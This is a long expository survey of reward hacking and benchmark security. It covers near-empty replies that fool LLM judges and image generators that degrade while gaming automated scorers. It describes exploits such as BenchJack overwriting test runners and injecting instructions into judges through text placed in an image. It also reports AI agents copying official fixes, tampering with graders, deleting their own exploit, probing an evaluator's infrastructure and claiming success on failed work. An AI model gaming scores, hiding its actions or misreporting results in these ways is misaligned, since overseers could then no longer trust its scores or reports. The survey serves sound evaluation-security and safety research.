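They then tried ten near-empty replies, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of these replies as correct and LLaMA3-70B accepted 80.6%. The proprietary models accepted fewer, averaging 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, but each accepted more than a third for some combinations of reply and question set. All of these judges were given the correct answer, so supplying a reference answer doesn't guarantee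 that a judge will reject a wrong reply.

High agreement with people does not show that a judge will reject near-empty replies, such as a single colon. Qwen2.5-72B matched human verdicts on ordinary replies with a kappa of 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90, but it accepted two thirds of the near-empty ones. Ordinary samples contain few such replies, so accepting them barely lowers a judge's measured agreement.

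Zhao and colleagues found a fairly effective repair for this weakness. They took 20,000 worked solutions, cut each one off after its first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way accepted 0.1% of the near-empty replies and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. Its training data did not include the ten test replies, so it had learned something more general than which specific replies to reject.

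Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also reduced false accepts. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. A later survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), attributes the weakness to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the reply, which would explain why removing the question helps. This method is of little use for creative tasks, because the judge needs the brief. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote was unreliable, and it made the results worse on the arithmetic questions.

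### Image generators trained against automatic scorers

Reinforcement learning produced the one-word replies in that training run without anyone designing them. It makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, including those the scorer overrates. Developers train image generators in the same way. The generator draws several pictures for a prompt, a scorer rates them, and training shifts the generator towards the higher-rated ones. Some scorers are programs that count objects or read lettering, and others are models trained to predict which picture people prefer.

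*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against three automated scorers. In the first experiment, an object detector checked whether a picture had the right number of objects in the right colours and positions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, but an independent quality score, DeQA, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. In the second, a text-recognition program compared the lettering in the picture with the requested words. Accuracy rose from 59% to 93%, and DeQA fell to 3.66.

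The third scorer, PickScore, predicts human preferences. With it, picture quality stayed high, but the generator produced almost the same picture from different random starting points. A benchmark that scores one picture at a time would not detect this loss of variety.

The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. Training then maximises

average score − β · D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new generator's output distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a well-chosen β, Liu and colleagues got 95% on objects and 92% on lettering with DeQA at 4.01 and 4.06, and the variety returned. Training took longer, and the problem still occurred for certain prompts. The object detector gave the damaged and the undamaged generator the same 95%, so its score could not have revealed which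 was which.

Other groups have seen the same pattern. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on text recognition produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a preference score called HPSv2 kept rising while the images collapsed into garish colours at around step 160. He and colleagues give a plausible explanation: a program that reads lettering ignores the rest of the picture, and a preference model is accurate only for pictures like those it learned from, but training soon produces pictures unlike them.

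In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained another generator, Janus-Pro, in four set-ups, each with a different reward: a preference score, an object detector, a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, and a combination of the first two. Training on the preference score produced bright, over-saturated scenes, while training on the detector or the matching model produced plain pictures of isolated objects. All four set-ups produced bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged into each other.

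To find out why no scorer had prevented this, they ran a known-answer test on 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but one was clean and the other had visible defects. The test measured how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, with a tie counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. The preference score got 53%, DeQA 51%, and the best existing scorer 68%. The object detector got 58%, with ties on 143 pairs, because it still recognizes a deformed racket as a racket. A steady DeQA score is therefore poor evidence that the shapes in a picture are right, which weakens the reassurance from Flow-GRPO.

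Hong and colleagues built a scorer by tuning the instructions given to a small vision-language model on about 200 example images until it separated clean images from defective ones. It scored 80% on the pairs. Adding this scorer to training on the preference score raised the realism rating on a benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55.

The other repairs also change how training uses the scores. A method by He and colleagues applies the drift penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures that the main scorer rates suspiciously higher than two other scorers. *Pref-GRPO* replaces absolute scores with comparisons between pictures for the same prompt, which made training more stable. *PAST* (August 2026) still described reward hacking in image generators as unresolved.

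## Security audits of the grading environment

The hollow game and the half-strength photo edits passed because the checks measured too little, although every check ran as designed. A security audit instead examines whether a submission can influence the grading itself. If it can, even a perfect test gives no protection, because the score need not depend on the test's result.

Well-known reviews of coding benchmarks have mostly concerned the quality of the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. OpenAI also found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions, according to *Auditing Reward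 Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026). OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but after auditing it, estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, without completing a single job. Better tests would not have prevented this. Daniel Kang, a co-author, explains in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that the benchmark did not store its test files securely, so an agent could overwrite them.

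### From the workspace to the score

Suppose an agent is editing the kettle video in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The container holds the footage, the brief, and perhaps, by mistake, the reference edit. The agent may also have administrator rights or internet access. When the agent finishes, the harness starts the verifier. If the verifier runs in the same container, the agent could have replaced any program the verifier calls.

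The verifier then opens the submission. If the submission is a program, the verifier runs the agent's code, and a model judge will read any text the submission contains. The verifier saves its measurements in a results file, and the harness takes the score from that file, so an agent that can write to it can supply its own score. Finally, a scoring rule defines what counts as a pass and what happens when a measurement is missing or the verifier crashes.

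*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known incidents of reward hacking and sorts their causes into eight classes of flaw. The table lists the classes roughly in the order they occur on this path, with the main fix for each.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, in its own files or online | Keep references out of the agent's environment and limit network access |
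| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | Grant only what each task needs |
| Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment, so the agent's changes affect the grading | Copy the artifact out and grade it elsewhere |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text or code from the agent with the grader's own privileges | Read answers as data in a fixed format, and run any necessary code in a sandbox |
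| Judge prompt injection | A model judge takes text in the submission as an instruction | Mark the submission off as data, require a fixed verdict format and cross-check with rules |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a log, report or measurement that the agent could have written | Measure the artifact again with a trusted program |
| Weak string matching | A loose comparison accepts any text that contains the expected words | Require near-exact matches for short answers |
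| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring rule skips a check or treats an error as a pass | Check the content of every task and count errors as failures |

Some of the earlier examples fit these classes. The hollow game passed because of untrusted output, the idle agent in τ-bench because of a logic gap, and the agent that printed the whole database because of weak string matching.

Answers can leak in ways that are harder to notice than a stray file. Zhu and colleagues describe how KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast programs for graphics chips, left correct results in the chip's memory, where a submission could read them. MLE-bench uses old machine-learning competitions and keeps the test answers hidden. Its designers split public data into training and test sets with a fixed random seed, so anyone with the original data can repeat the split and recover the answers, even if file permissions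 block access to the hidden copy.

Wang and colleagues turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for designers to answer before release. One question is whether the scorer silently drops crashed or failed tasks from the total, much as GameASG-Bench does with "not applicable" checks. For another, reviewers go through every input that the scorer reads and consider what would happen if the agent controlled it. Zhu and colleagues' earlier checklist partly overlaps with it, including on isolating the agent from the answers, but is mainly about whether the tasks and tests measure the intended ability.

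### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Checking every new benchmark and revision by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent through an audit. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where its grader takes in data from the agent under test. It then searches the code for each class of flaw. Finally, it builds and runs an exploit, studies the tasks where the exploit failed, and tries to improve it.

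The rules require the exploit to run through the benchmark's official entry point and forbid BenchJack from altering the benchmark beforehand. The exploit may use only information that a model could observe, and actions it could take, during an evaluation.

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues reported the results of running BenchJack on ten benchmarks of programming, web, desktop and command-line tasks. BenchJack listed 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. They passed all 17 tasks in FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long programming jobs, and 74 of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench. On the tenth, a mixed collection called AgentBench, the exploit worked only on the database tasks, which make up 300 of the 903 tasks.

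The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score. Isolation failures were relatively few but often affected every task. Isolation failures and untrusted output were the flaws that most often made an exploit work across a whole benchmark.

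### How SWE-bench could report tests that never passed

For each SWE-bench task, the agent receives a description of a fault in an open-source project and submits a patch, a file of changes to the code. The evaluator applies the patch to a copy of the project in a container, runs the project's tests there and reads the results from the test program's output.

The designers foresaw that an agent might alter the tests, so before grading, the evaluator restores every test file that the official fix changed. But a patch can also add new files, and the test program automatically loads certain kinds of file that it finds in the project. Code in such a file can change the result reported for each test. With nine lines of such code, Wang and colleagues made almost every task count as solved without repairing any fault. Better tests would not have prevented this, because the submission could alter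 the container that produced the results.

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness had a simpler version of the flaw because it ran the verifier in the same sandbox the agent had just used. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the maintainers' revision of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested this with a scripted agent. The agent edited no source code, but it got full marks by replacing the test runner with a program that always reported a pass.

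Version 2 saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies them to a fresh copy of the project and runs the verifier there. This discards replaced programs and other changes outside the patch, but keeps any harmful file inside it, which was the route of attack in SWE-bench Verified. The new verifier therefore also restores test data and removes test files written by the agent if they collide with the hidden ones. Re-grading still cannot catch every forgery, so Dan and colleagues also audit the agents' traces.

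### What a searcher finds with and without the code

BenchJack reads a benchmark's code before it attacks, which an agent under test normally cannot do, so its scores show what is possible for an attacker with that access. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that a model might find some of them hard to construct. At least one exploit, against WebArena, is beyond what a model could arrange for itself, because the same stand-in model answered both the agent's calls and the judge's. That would happen in practice only if an evaluator used the model under test as its own judge.

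Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave their attackers less information. Three frontier models received only the task description and an instruction to pass without doing the work. They succeeded on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they succeeded on 13 of 89, whereas BenchJack's exploit passed more than 90% of the Terminal-Bench tasks it attacked. These attackers were still following an order to cheat, so 16% is not an estimate of how often agents do so unprompted. (Agents have copied answers and tampered with graders in ordinary runs, but that evidence comes from traces.)

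One KernelBench task shows how much access to the verifier's code can matter. The verifier scored a submission by its speed relative to a reference program. On two occasions, attackers who could read the code found a way to slow the reference down, and one of them got a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. None of 49 attempts without the code used this method, although it did not strictly require the code.

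The result also depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, so a low success rate may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough yet. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an earlier audit by the team behind BenchJack scored 73% on OSWorld. A month later the score was above 90%, more likely because the exploit had improved than because OSWorld had become less secure. Rajan compared attackers on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, looking for wrong patches that the tests would accept. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%.

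### Patching and attacking again

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, using BenchJack's exploit and list of flaws. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But BenchJack found new exploits when it attacked the patched benchmarks, and only four patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half.

After this one round of patching, the new exploits passed 6% of tasks in WebArena, 8% in OSWorld and 23% in SWE-bench Pro. They still passed 80% in SWE-bench Verified, 90% in SkillsBench (a set of coding-skill tasks) and 95% in Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a patch holds is the source of the data the grader reads. The agent cannot easily change data that a different user, process or container produces. The Terminal-Bench patch put secret random markers around the test output to prove it was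 genuine. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace the program that wrote the text between the markers.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have similar tasks, so it is useful to compare their patches. The patch for Verified banned certain file names, so the next exploit used an ordinary source file. The patch for Pro made the workspace read-only, closed the network and moved the reading of results outside the container. These changes protected all 465 tasks in projects not written in Python. The 171 tasks that remained hackable were all in Python projects, and they made up only 23% of all tasks but about 64% of the Python tasks.

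Wang and colleagues continued the loop for three rounds on the four benchmarks that had responded best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. They report that the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to below 10%, although AgentBench had started at only a third. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero. They left out the benchmarks with basic design flaws because more patches would not have fixed them. Where the agent and the grader share a process or a container, the agent can change or bypass the patch too, so the benchmark has to be redesigned.

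Patching a benchmark against exploits can make it unfair to honest agents. In OSWorld, an agent can declare a task impossible, and BenchJack exploited this by doing so immediately. A patch then required three other actions first. The next exploit waited three times before declaring the task impossible and still passed 29 tasks, while an honest agent that recognised an impossible task at once would now fail. Another patch gave a score of zero on every task whose expected answer came from the machine that the agent controlled, which blocks the exploit but also fails good work on those tasks. BenchJack's loop has only an attacker and a defender, so it doesn't measure this loss, which lowers *a* in the formula for the reported success rate.

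Zhong and colleagues address the problem by adding a solver, a third agent that attempts the task honestly after each patch. If the solver fails, the loop discards the patch. To save computing time on KernelBench, they replaced the solver with a single reference solution, and the patches blocked a legitimate build method that the reference did not use.

Their loop also lets repairs spread between tasks that share grading code. On KernelBench, where all the tasks use the same verifier, the success rate of known exploits fell from 62% to 0%, and that of Claude Opus 4.7, attacking without hints, fell from 61% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, which have much less in common, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. A later loop, cited by Rajan, kept the verifier in an isolated sandbox and reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

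### How the maintainers responded

The clearest change has been at Terminal-Bench, whose tasks run on a framework called Harbor. On May 15, 2026, Harbor (2026) introduced an option to run the verifier in a separate sandbox. The task's author lists the artifacts to copy into that sandbox, and the verifier can't access anything else, including running programs and files the author forgot to list. Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose dataset Shaw (2026) published in July, uses separate containers for the agent and the verifier. Terminal-Bench also runs a cheating agent on new tasks as part of its review.

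Under the versioning policy that Terminal-Bench adopted with version 4.0, when maintainers change a verifier, for example to close a loophole, they re-grade the saved artifacts instead of running the agents again. Agents can still search for solutions because they have open internet access, but they are instructed not to, which the maintainers call surprisingly effective. The maintainers removed two tasks in version 4.0 because solutions were public. For the earlier 2.0 leaderboard, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires traces for all passing runs and gives zero to any run that used such a shortcut.

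SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers released a repaired version in October 2026. It re-grades solutions in a fresh container, limits the agent's network access to the model itself, and removes the project history that contained the official fixes. Before that, evaluators had to make their own repairs. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the history to a hidden folder and blocking GitHub, and warns that the official images might remain unpatched. Hiding the history was weaker than removing it because the folder was still inside the agent's container. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agentic benchmarks it used allowed agents to copy solutions from project history or through web search. Laguna's developers removed the history from the affected images and offered the changes to the maintainers.

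What has happened to the other benchmarks in the audit is less clear. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark as flawed but still covers 484 of its tasks. These changes also cannot all be attributed to BenchJack, because Harbor's announcement came in the same month as the audit and does not mention it.

Isolation has not made the tests stricter. Rajan attacked the repaired benchmarks in November 2026 and found wrong patches that passed in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2. Such patches can pass without touching the grader because the tests never check the behaviour the patches get wrong. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, attacks succeeded on 2 of 62 tasks.

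### The same flaws in media tasks

None of BenchJack's ten benchmarks is mainly about media, but the flaws carry over easily to media tasks. The main repair also carries over, because a harness can copy a finished video or photo to another container. Terminal-Bench 3.0 already does this with music scores and computer-aided design files.

A **reference edit left in the workspace** is the media equivalent of answers shipped with a test. If the designer packages the whole task folder, it can include the target image used for the final comparison, which the agent can then copy. Designers can guard against this by adding the reference only to the verifier's container, after the agent has stopped. That may not be enough if the reference is public. For example, if a restoration task was made by damaging a well-known photograph, an agent with internet access could find the original, which is the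 same weakness MLE-bench has.

A verifier that scores a video from its metadata relies on untrusted output, because the agent can write the fields that record the file's length and frame rate. Such a verifier could accept a ten-second video labelled as sixty seconds. A separate container protects the measuring tool but doesn't prevent this, because the false label is in the file. The verifier has to decode the video, count the frames and measure the sound itself. The same applies if the agent delivers a loudness report or a list of completed edits with the video.

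**Text in an image** can act as an instruction to a model judge. The agent could add a small caption stating that the video meets every requirement, much as the null models described above put false information into their replies. A designer can mark off a written answer or strip suspicious phrases from it, but words in a picture are part of the work being judged. Real advertisements are full of claims about quality, so rejecting every picture with persuasive text would fail legitimate submissions. It is safer to ask the judge narrow questions about what is visible, such as whether the kettle is pouring water, and to have a program check length, resolution and sound.

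Verifiers that re-render saved projects, as Yang and colleagues' does, also need securing, because some editing programs allow scripts inside project files, and opening such a file can run the agent's code. The verifier should therefore render the project in a disposable container that holds neither the reference nor the results file. A separate program should then compare the finished image with the reference.

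## What agents did in ordinary benchmark runs

BenchJack's exploits show how far an agent could raise its score by attacking a benchmark, but not how often agents take shortcuts when nobody has told them to. The evidence for that comes from traces of ordinary runs on benchmarks whose designers were not trying to elicit shortcuts.

Scores don't reveal copying, because a copied answer gets the same score as one the agent worked out itself. The files left in the workspace can also mislead. Wang and colleagues mention a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview deleted its exploit after running it. Anyone inspecting the final files would have missed the exploit, but a log stored outside the agent's reach would still contain the command.

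### How researchers search traces

The 15 coding agents in Timeline-Bench took 111,636 actions in total, so nobody reads them all. The easiest way to look for shortcuts is to search the text for strings that suggest one, such as the name of the reference file or the command `git log`, which lists a project's past changes. Anyone can repeat the search and get the same result, but it misses any shortcut the searcher did not think of. It also flags runs without shortcuts, because programmers often read a project's history to learn why the code looks as it does. Somebody therefore has to check what the agent did next.

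A model can read the whole trace and notice shortcuts that nobody listed in advance. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives each trace to several reviewer models, along with the official score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence that something is wrong from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. Averaging protects against one reviewer's false alarm, but a subtle shortcut that only one reviewer recognises may average below 5 and go unreported.

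The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses a model as a monitor. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes how AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor misses some cheating, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

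False alarms matter just as much when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 contains a shortcut and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, it raises about ten false alarms for every real case. People therefore have to check the flagged runs, but they are slow and disagree about borderline cases, as Luo and colleagues did.

Asking the agent is much less reliable. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not consistently admit their attempts, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have sincerely believed the action was allowed.

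The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide, because they often cheated without discussing it. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Thaman found that models were more open, giving an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, as quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Even at that rate, a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss more than a quarter of the episodes.

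Because of such weaknesses, Wang and colleagues argue that designers should look for holes in a benchmark before running any agent on it. Trace monitoring catches a shortcut only after an agent has taken it, costs money for every run, and proved unreliable in several studies they cite.

### Copied fixes and altered scorers in software runs

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported frequent reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues put the rate at more than 30% of evaluation runs. In some runs, the agent's code searched the records of the functions that had called it, which can include the scorer's variables. In others, it replaced parts of a program while that program was running.

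o3's heavy reward hacking was on RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems, so the 30% rate does not apply to agents' work in general. The rate also depends on the instructions. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a participant in a one-week course project ran o3 ten times on a task to optimise a training run, and a model judge flagged all ten runs for reward hacking. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but adding a more situational instruction reduced the number to three in ten. Ten runs on one task are limited evidence, though a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance alone.

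METR has continued to find this behaviour in newer models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes improvements to METR's automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Better monitors detect more cheating, which may partly explain the record rate.

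IQuestLab announced that its open coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the official fix from the project's history. *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, traces this to outdated container images that still included changes made after the bug was reported. IQuestLab repeated the evaluation with the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

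The score dropped less than the amount of copying would suggest. On 500 tasks, 81.4% is 407 passes, so about 100 of them came from copying. If the model could not have passed those tasks without copying, its score would have fallen to about 61%. It passed only 26 fewer tasks in the second evaluation, which suggests that it could solve most of the tasks on which it had copied. The share of copied answers is therefore useful for understanding how the agent worked, but it exaggerates the effect of copying on the score. However, the model may have known some of the fixes from training, and IQuestLab ran the second evaluation itself.

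CAISI found much lower rates of cheating in its own logs. It divides cheating into solution contamination, in which the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which the agent exploits a gap in the scoring without fulfilling the spirit of the task. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer versions of the code on GitHub or installed them with a package manager, which led to a successful solution in at least 0.1% of the logs. On coding benchmarks, CAISI also saw agents disable assertions, which are checks inside a program, and add test-specific logic.

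On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, the rate was at least 0.3%. The agent has to break into a practice system to find a secret string called a "flag", and people have published solutions to many such puzzles. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a task, one such case for o3, and none for nine other models.

AISI uses similar flag-finding tasks, and every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Much of the gap between this and CAISI's 0.3% may arise because CAISI counts tasks solved by cheating, while AISI counts any attempt to go outside the permitted scope, successful or not. The models and tasks also differ.

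The attempts to cheat included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. One task was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and it attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models.

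Outsiders can check such findings only if evaluators publish their traces. SWE-bench's maintainers host the logs of leaderboard entries. CAISI notes that after the history loophole was discovered, these logs allowed others to assess how it had affected the results. Terminal-Bench's 2.0 leaderboard also requires traces for passing runs.

### Nearly 900 video-editing runs

Timeline-Bench, published in September 2026, contains 56 creative assignments. Gupta and colleagues bought 11 as project packages, took 15 from Cinestudy, a public site with editing exercises, and commissioned productions for the other 30. One brief asks for a 60-second brand story from about four hours of footage, and another for a travel commercial made mostly from 603 photographs.

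Ten models ran in the same open-source harness, and four of them also ran in their developers' own harnesses. Two more agents used GPT-6 Astra. One received written editing advice, and the other operated the editing program DaVinci Resolve by mouse and keyboard. Each of the 16 agents attempted every task once, with a five-hour limit, for a total of 896 runs.

To check for copying, Gupta and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the 56 reference edits with those of the 5,003 input files. They found no match, so no workspace contained an exact copy of a reference. This check would have missed a re-encoded copy, which would have a different fingerprint. They also scanned the complete traces, including the output of every tool, and found that no agent had fetched a web page, downloaded a reference edit or opened the place where the references were stored. The only web activity was 29 searches,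 in 18 runs by the agent that used Resolve.

This is good evidence that agents did not copy the references, so the scores don't need the kind of correction that IQuest-Coder's did. But agents had little opportunity to copy on most tasks, because the commissioned reference edits were made for the benchmark. An agent could have found the reference edits for the 15 Cinestudy tasks, which came from public submissions. Every brief also prohibited searching for finished edits, and without runs that lacked this rule, nobody can tell whether agents would have searched if allowed. The scan covered only retrieval, so it doesn't measure how often agents took other shortcuts, such as looping a shot to fill the time.

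The agents' closing messages were much less reassuring, because a claim of success gave a reader no useful information about whether the video had passed. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each message as a claim of full success, partial success or failure, or as a progress note, and the authors checked the labels. Agents claimed full success in 93% of all runs and in 95.5% of the runs whose video failed a test. The overall figure is probably lower because 33 runs delivered no video.

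Most of the videos counted in the 95.5% failed only the quality test, which the agents could not run themselves, so the figure is not a rate of deception. All but one of the 15 coding agents inspected their own output in at least 86% of runs, but only 5.5% of the problems they reported concerned pacing, story or choice of shots. They seem to have looked for technical defects and treated a video without any as finished.

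### Workarounds for agents that cannot hear or watch

Some methods are hard to classify even with the whole trace. MMTB, released in May 2026, has several examples because Heo and colleagues deliberately gave some agents no direct way to hear audio or watch video. They based its 105 tasks on paid work, mostly from advertisements on freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. The agents had ten minutes per task and could use ordinary command-line tools.

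In one task, the agent had to choose a musical recording by the quality of its sound. An agent with an audio tool listened to each recording. Another could view images but not hear, so it plotted the pitch and used statistics about the files. A text-only agent read the brief and guessed a filename. In a second task, about repairing video whose sound and picture had drifted out of sync, the text-only agent sorted the clips using only their stream metadata. In a third, about what people in a meeting were pointing at, it transcribed the speech and read the text in individual frames.

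Heo and colleagues regard such workarounds as evidence about the workflow rather than contamination to suppress, since banning them would make the tasks less realistic. The workarounds also show what an agent lacks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model, the text-only agent solved 12.4% of the tasks, and one that could also process images, audio and video solved 37.1%. The workarounds were hardly shortcuts in the everyday sense, because agents that lacked one of these abilities and succeeded through conversion tools spent on average 1.6 to 7.7 times as much as the fully equipped agent on the same tasks.

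Others would say that an agent always spoils the measurement when it bypasses the intended skill. AISI counts workarounds and unintended solutions as cheating if the task should not permit them. CAISI does not require an agent to have broken an explicit rule to count its behavior as cheating, and does not try to judge whether the agent should have known better. Researchers applied similar reasoning to earlier tests in which models answered questions about pictures. Models could often guess the answer from the wording of the question, and researchers treated this as a fault in the tests because a high score no longer showed that a model had used the picture.

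The dispute is easier to settle one method at a time. If someone replaced the recordings but kept the filenames and metadata, an agent working from a transcript or a pitch plot would get different data and could change its answer, so its method depends on the content. An agent that guesses from the filename would give the same answer. With four recordings, it would be right a quarter of the time without any musical judgment. Using metadata falls between these two cases, because a technician would reasonably check it when sound and picture drift apart, but it can also reveal how the task's author prepared the files.

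Results from both benchmarks support treating transcripts as real access to the sound. In Timeline-Bench, coding agents could access the sound only through transcription, and they missed 5.9% of the spoken lines that the briefs required. The agent in Resolve had no transcription tool and missed 41.5%. In MMTB, OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.2 solved six tasks that the fully equipped Gemini agent did not, including one it solved by reading text from photographed pages. The Gemini agent solved 28 that Codex did not. One of these involved matching a screen reader's speech to the item highlighted on the screen. Codex tried to combine a transcript with text from the frames and ran out of time.

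Guessing seems to have helped little, since the text-only Gemini agent solved none of the 11 tasks that required musical understanding. Heo and colleagues had also removed tasks with trivial shortcuts before release, so they don't accept every workaround. Whether transcripts are acceptable depends on what the score is meant to show. They are fine for showing that an agent can complete paid media work, but showing that it can hear requires comparing agents with and without audio tools. MMTB scores only the final files, so telling these cases apart requires the logs.

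### What low and high rates can show

The rates from ordinary runs range from zero to more than 30%, but they measure different things.

| Source | Runs | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, citing METR | o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Runs with reward hacking | Over 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench | Correct answers copied from project history | About 25% |
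| The Decoder, on AISI's tests | GPT-5.4 on cybersecurity tasks | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 14.1% |
| CAISI | Cybench | Runs solved by cheating | At least 0.3% |
| CAISI | SWE-bench Verified | Runs solved by cheating | At least 0.1% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Timeline-Bench | Runs that retrieved a reference edit | 0% |

If no cases are found in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. That limit is 0.33% for Timeline-Bench's 896 runs, or 1.25% for 240 runs if only the 15 Cinestudy tasks offered a reference to find. The real uncertainty is larger, because runs by the same model are not independent and a new model may behave differently. A low rate also applies only to the instructions, network access and search method used. It is reassuring about the existing scores, but it doesn't show that the checker would withstand an agent that tried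 harder.

A high rate is stronger evidence than a low one in one respect, because even a few confirmed cases prove that agents find the loophole without help. But the rate does not transfer to other tasks, and agents may try shortcuts on a single broken or impossible task that they would not try on a sound one.

How much cheating distorts a score depends on more than how often it happens. Copying on about 100 tasks raised IQuest-Coder's score by roughly five percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was trying to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative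 long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge what the model could do.

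## Experiments that plant a shortcut and count who takes it

Rates from ordinary runs are hard to compare, because nobody knows how many of the runs offered a shortcut in the first place. The observed rate is a product:

observed rate = share of runs that offer a shortcut × share of those in which the agent takes it.

Planting a shortcut in every task lets researchers measure how often agents take one when it is available. Without that control, a rate of 5% could mean that agents took every shortcut in a benchmark where one task in 20 had one, or that every task had one and agents took it one time in 20. Researchers also know what using the planted shortcut looks like, so a program can often record it, and nobody has to infer from a trace what the agent intended. The resulting rate does not measure how common such shortcuts are elsewhere.

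### Tests that contradict the task

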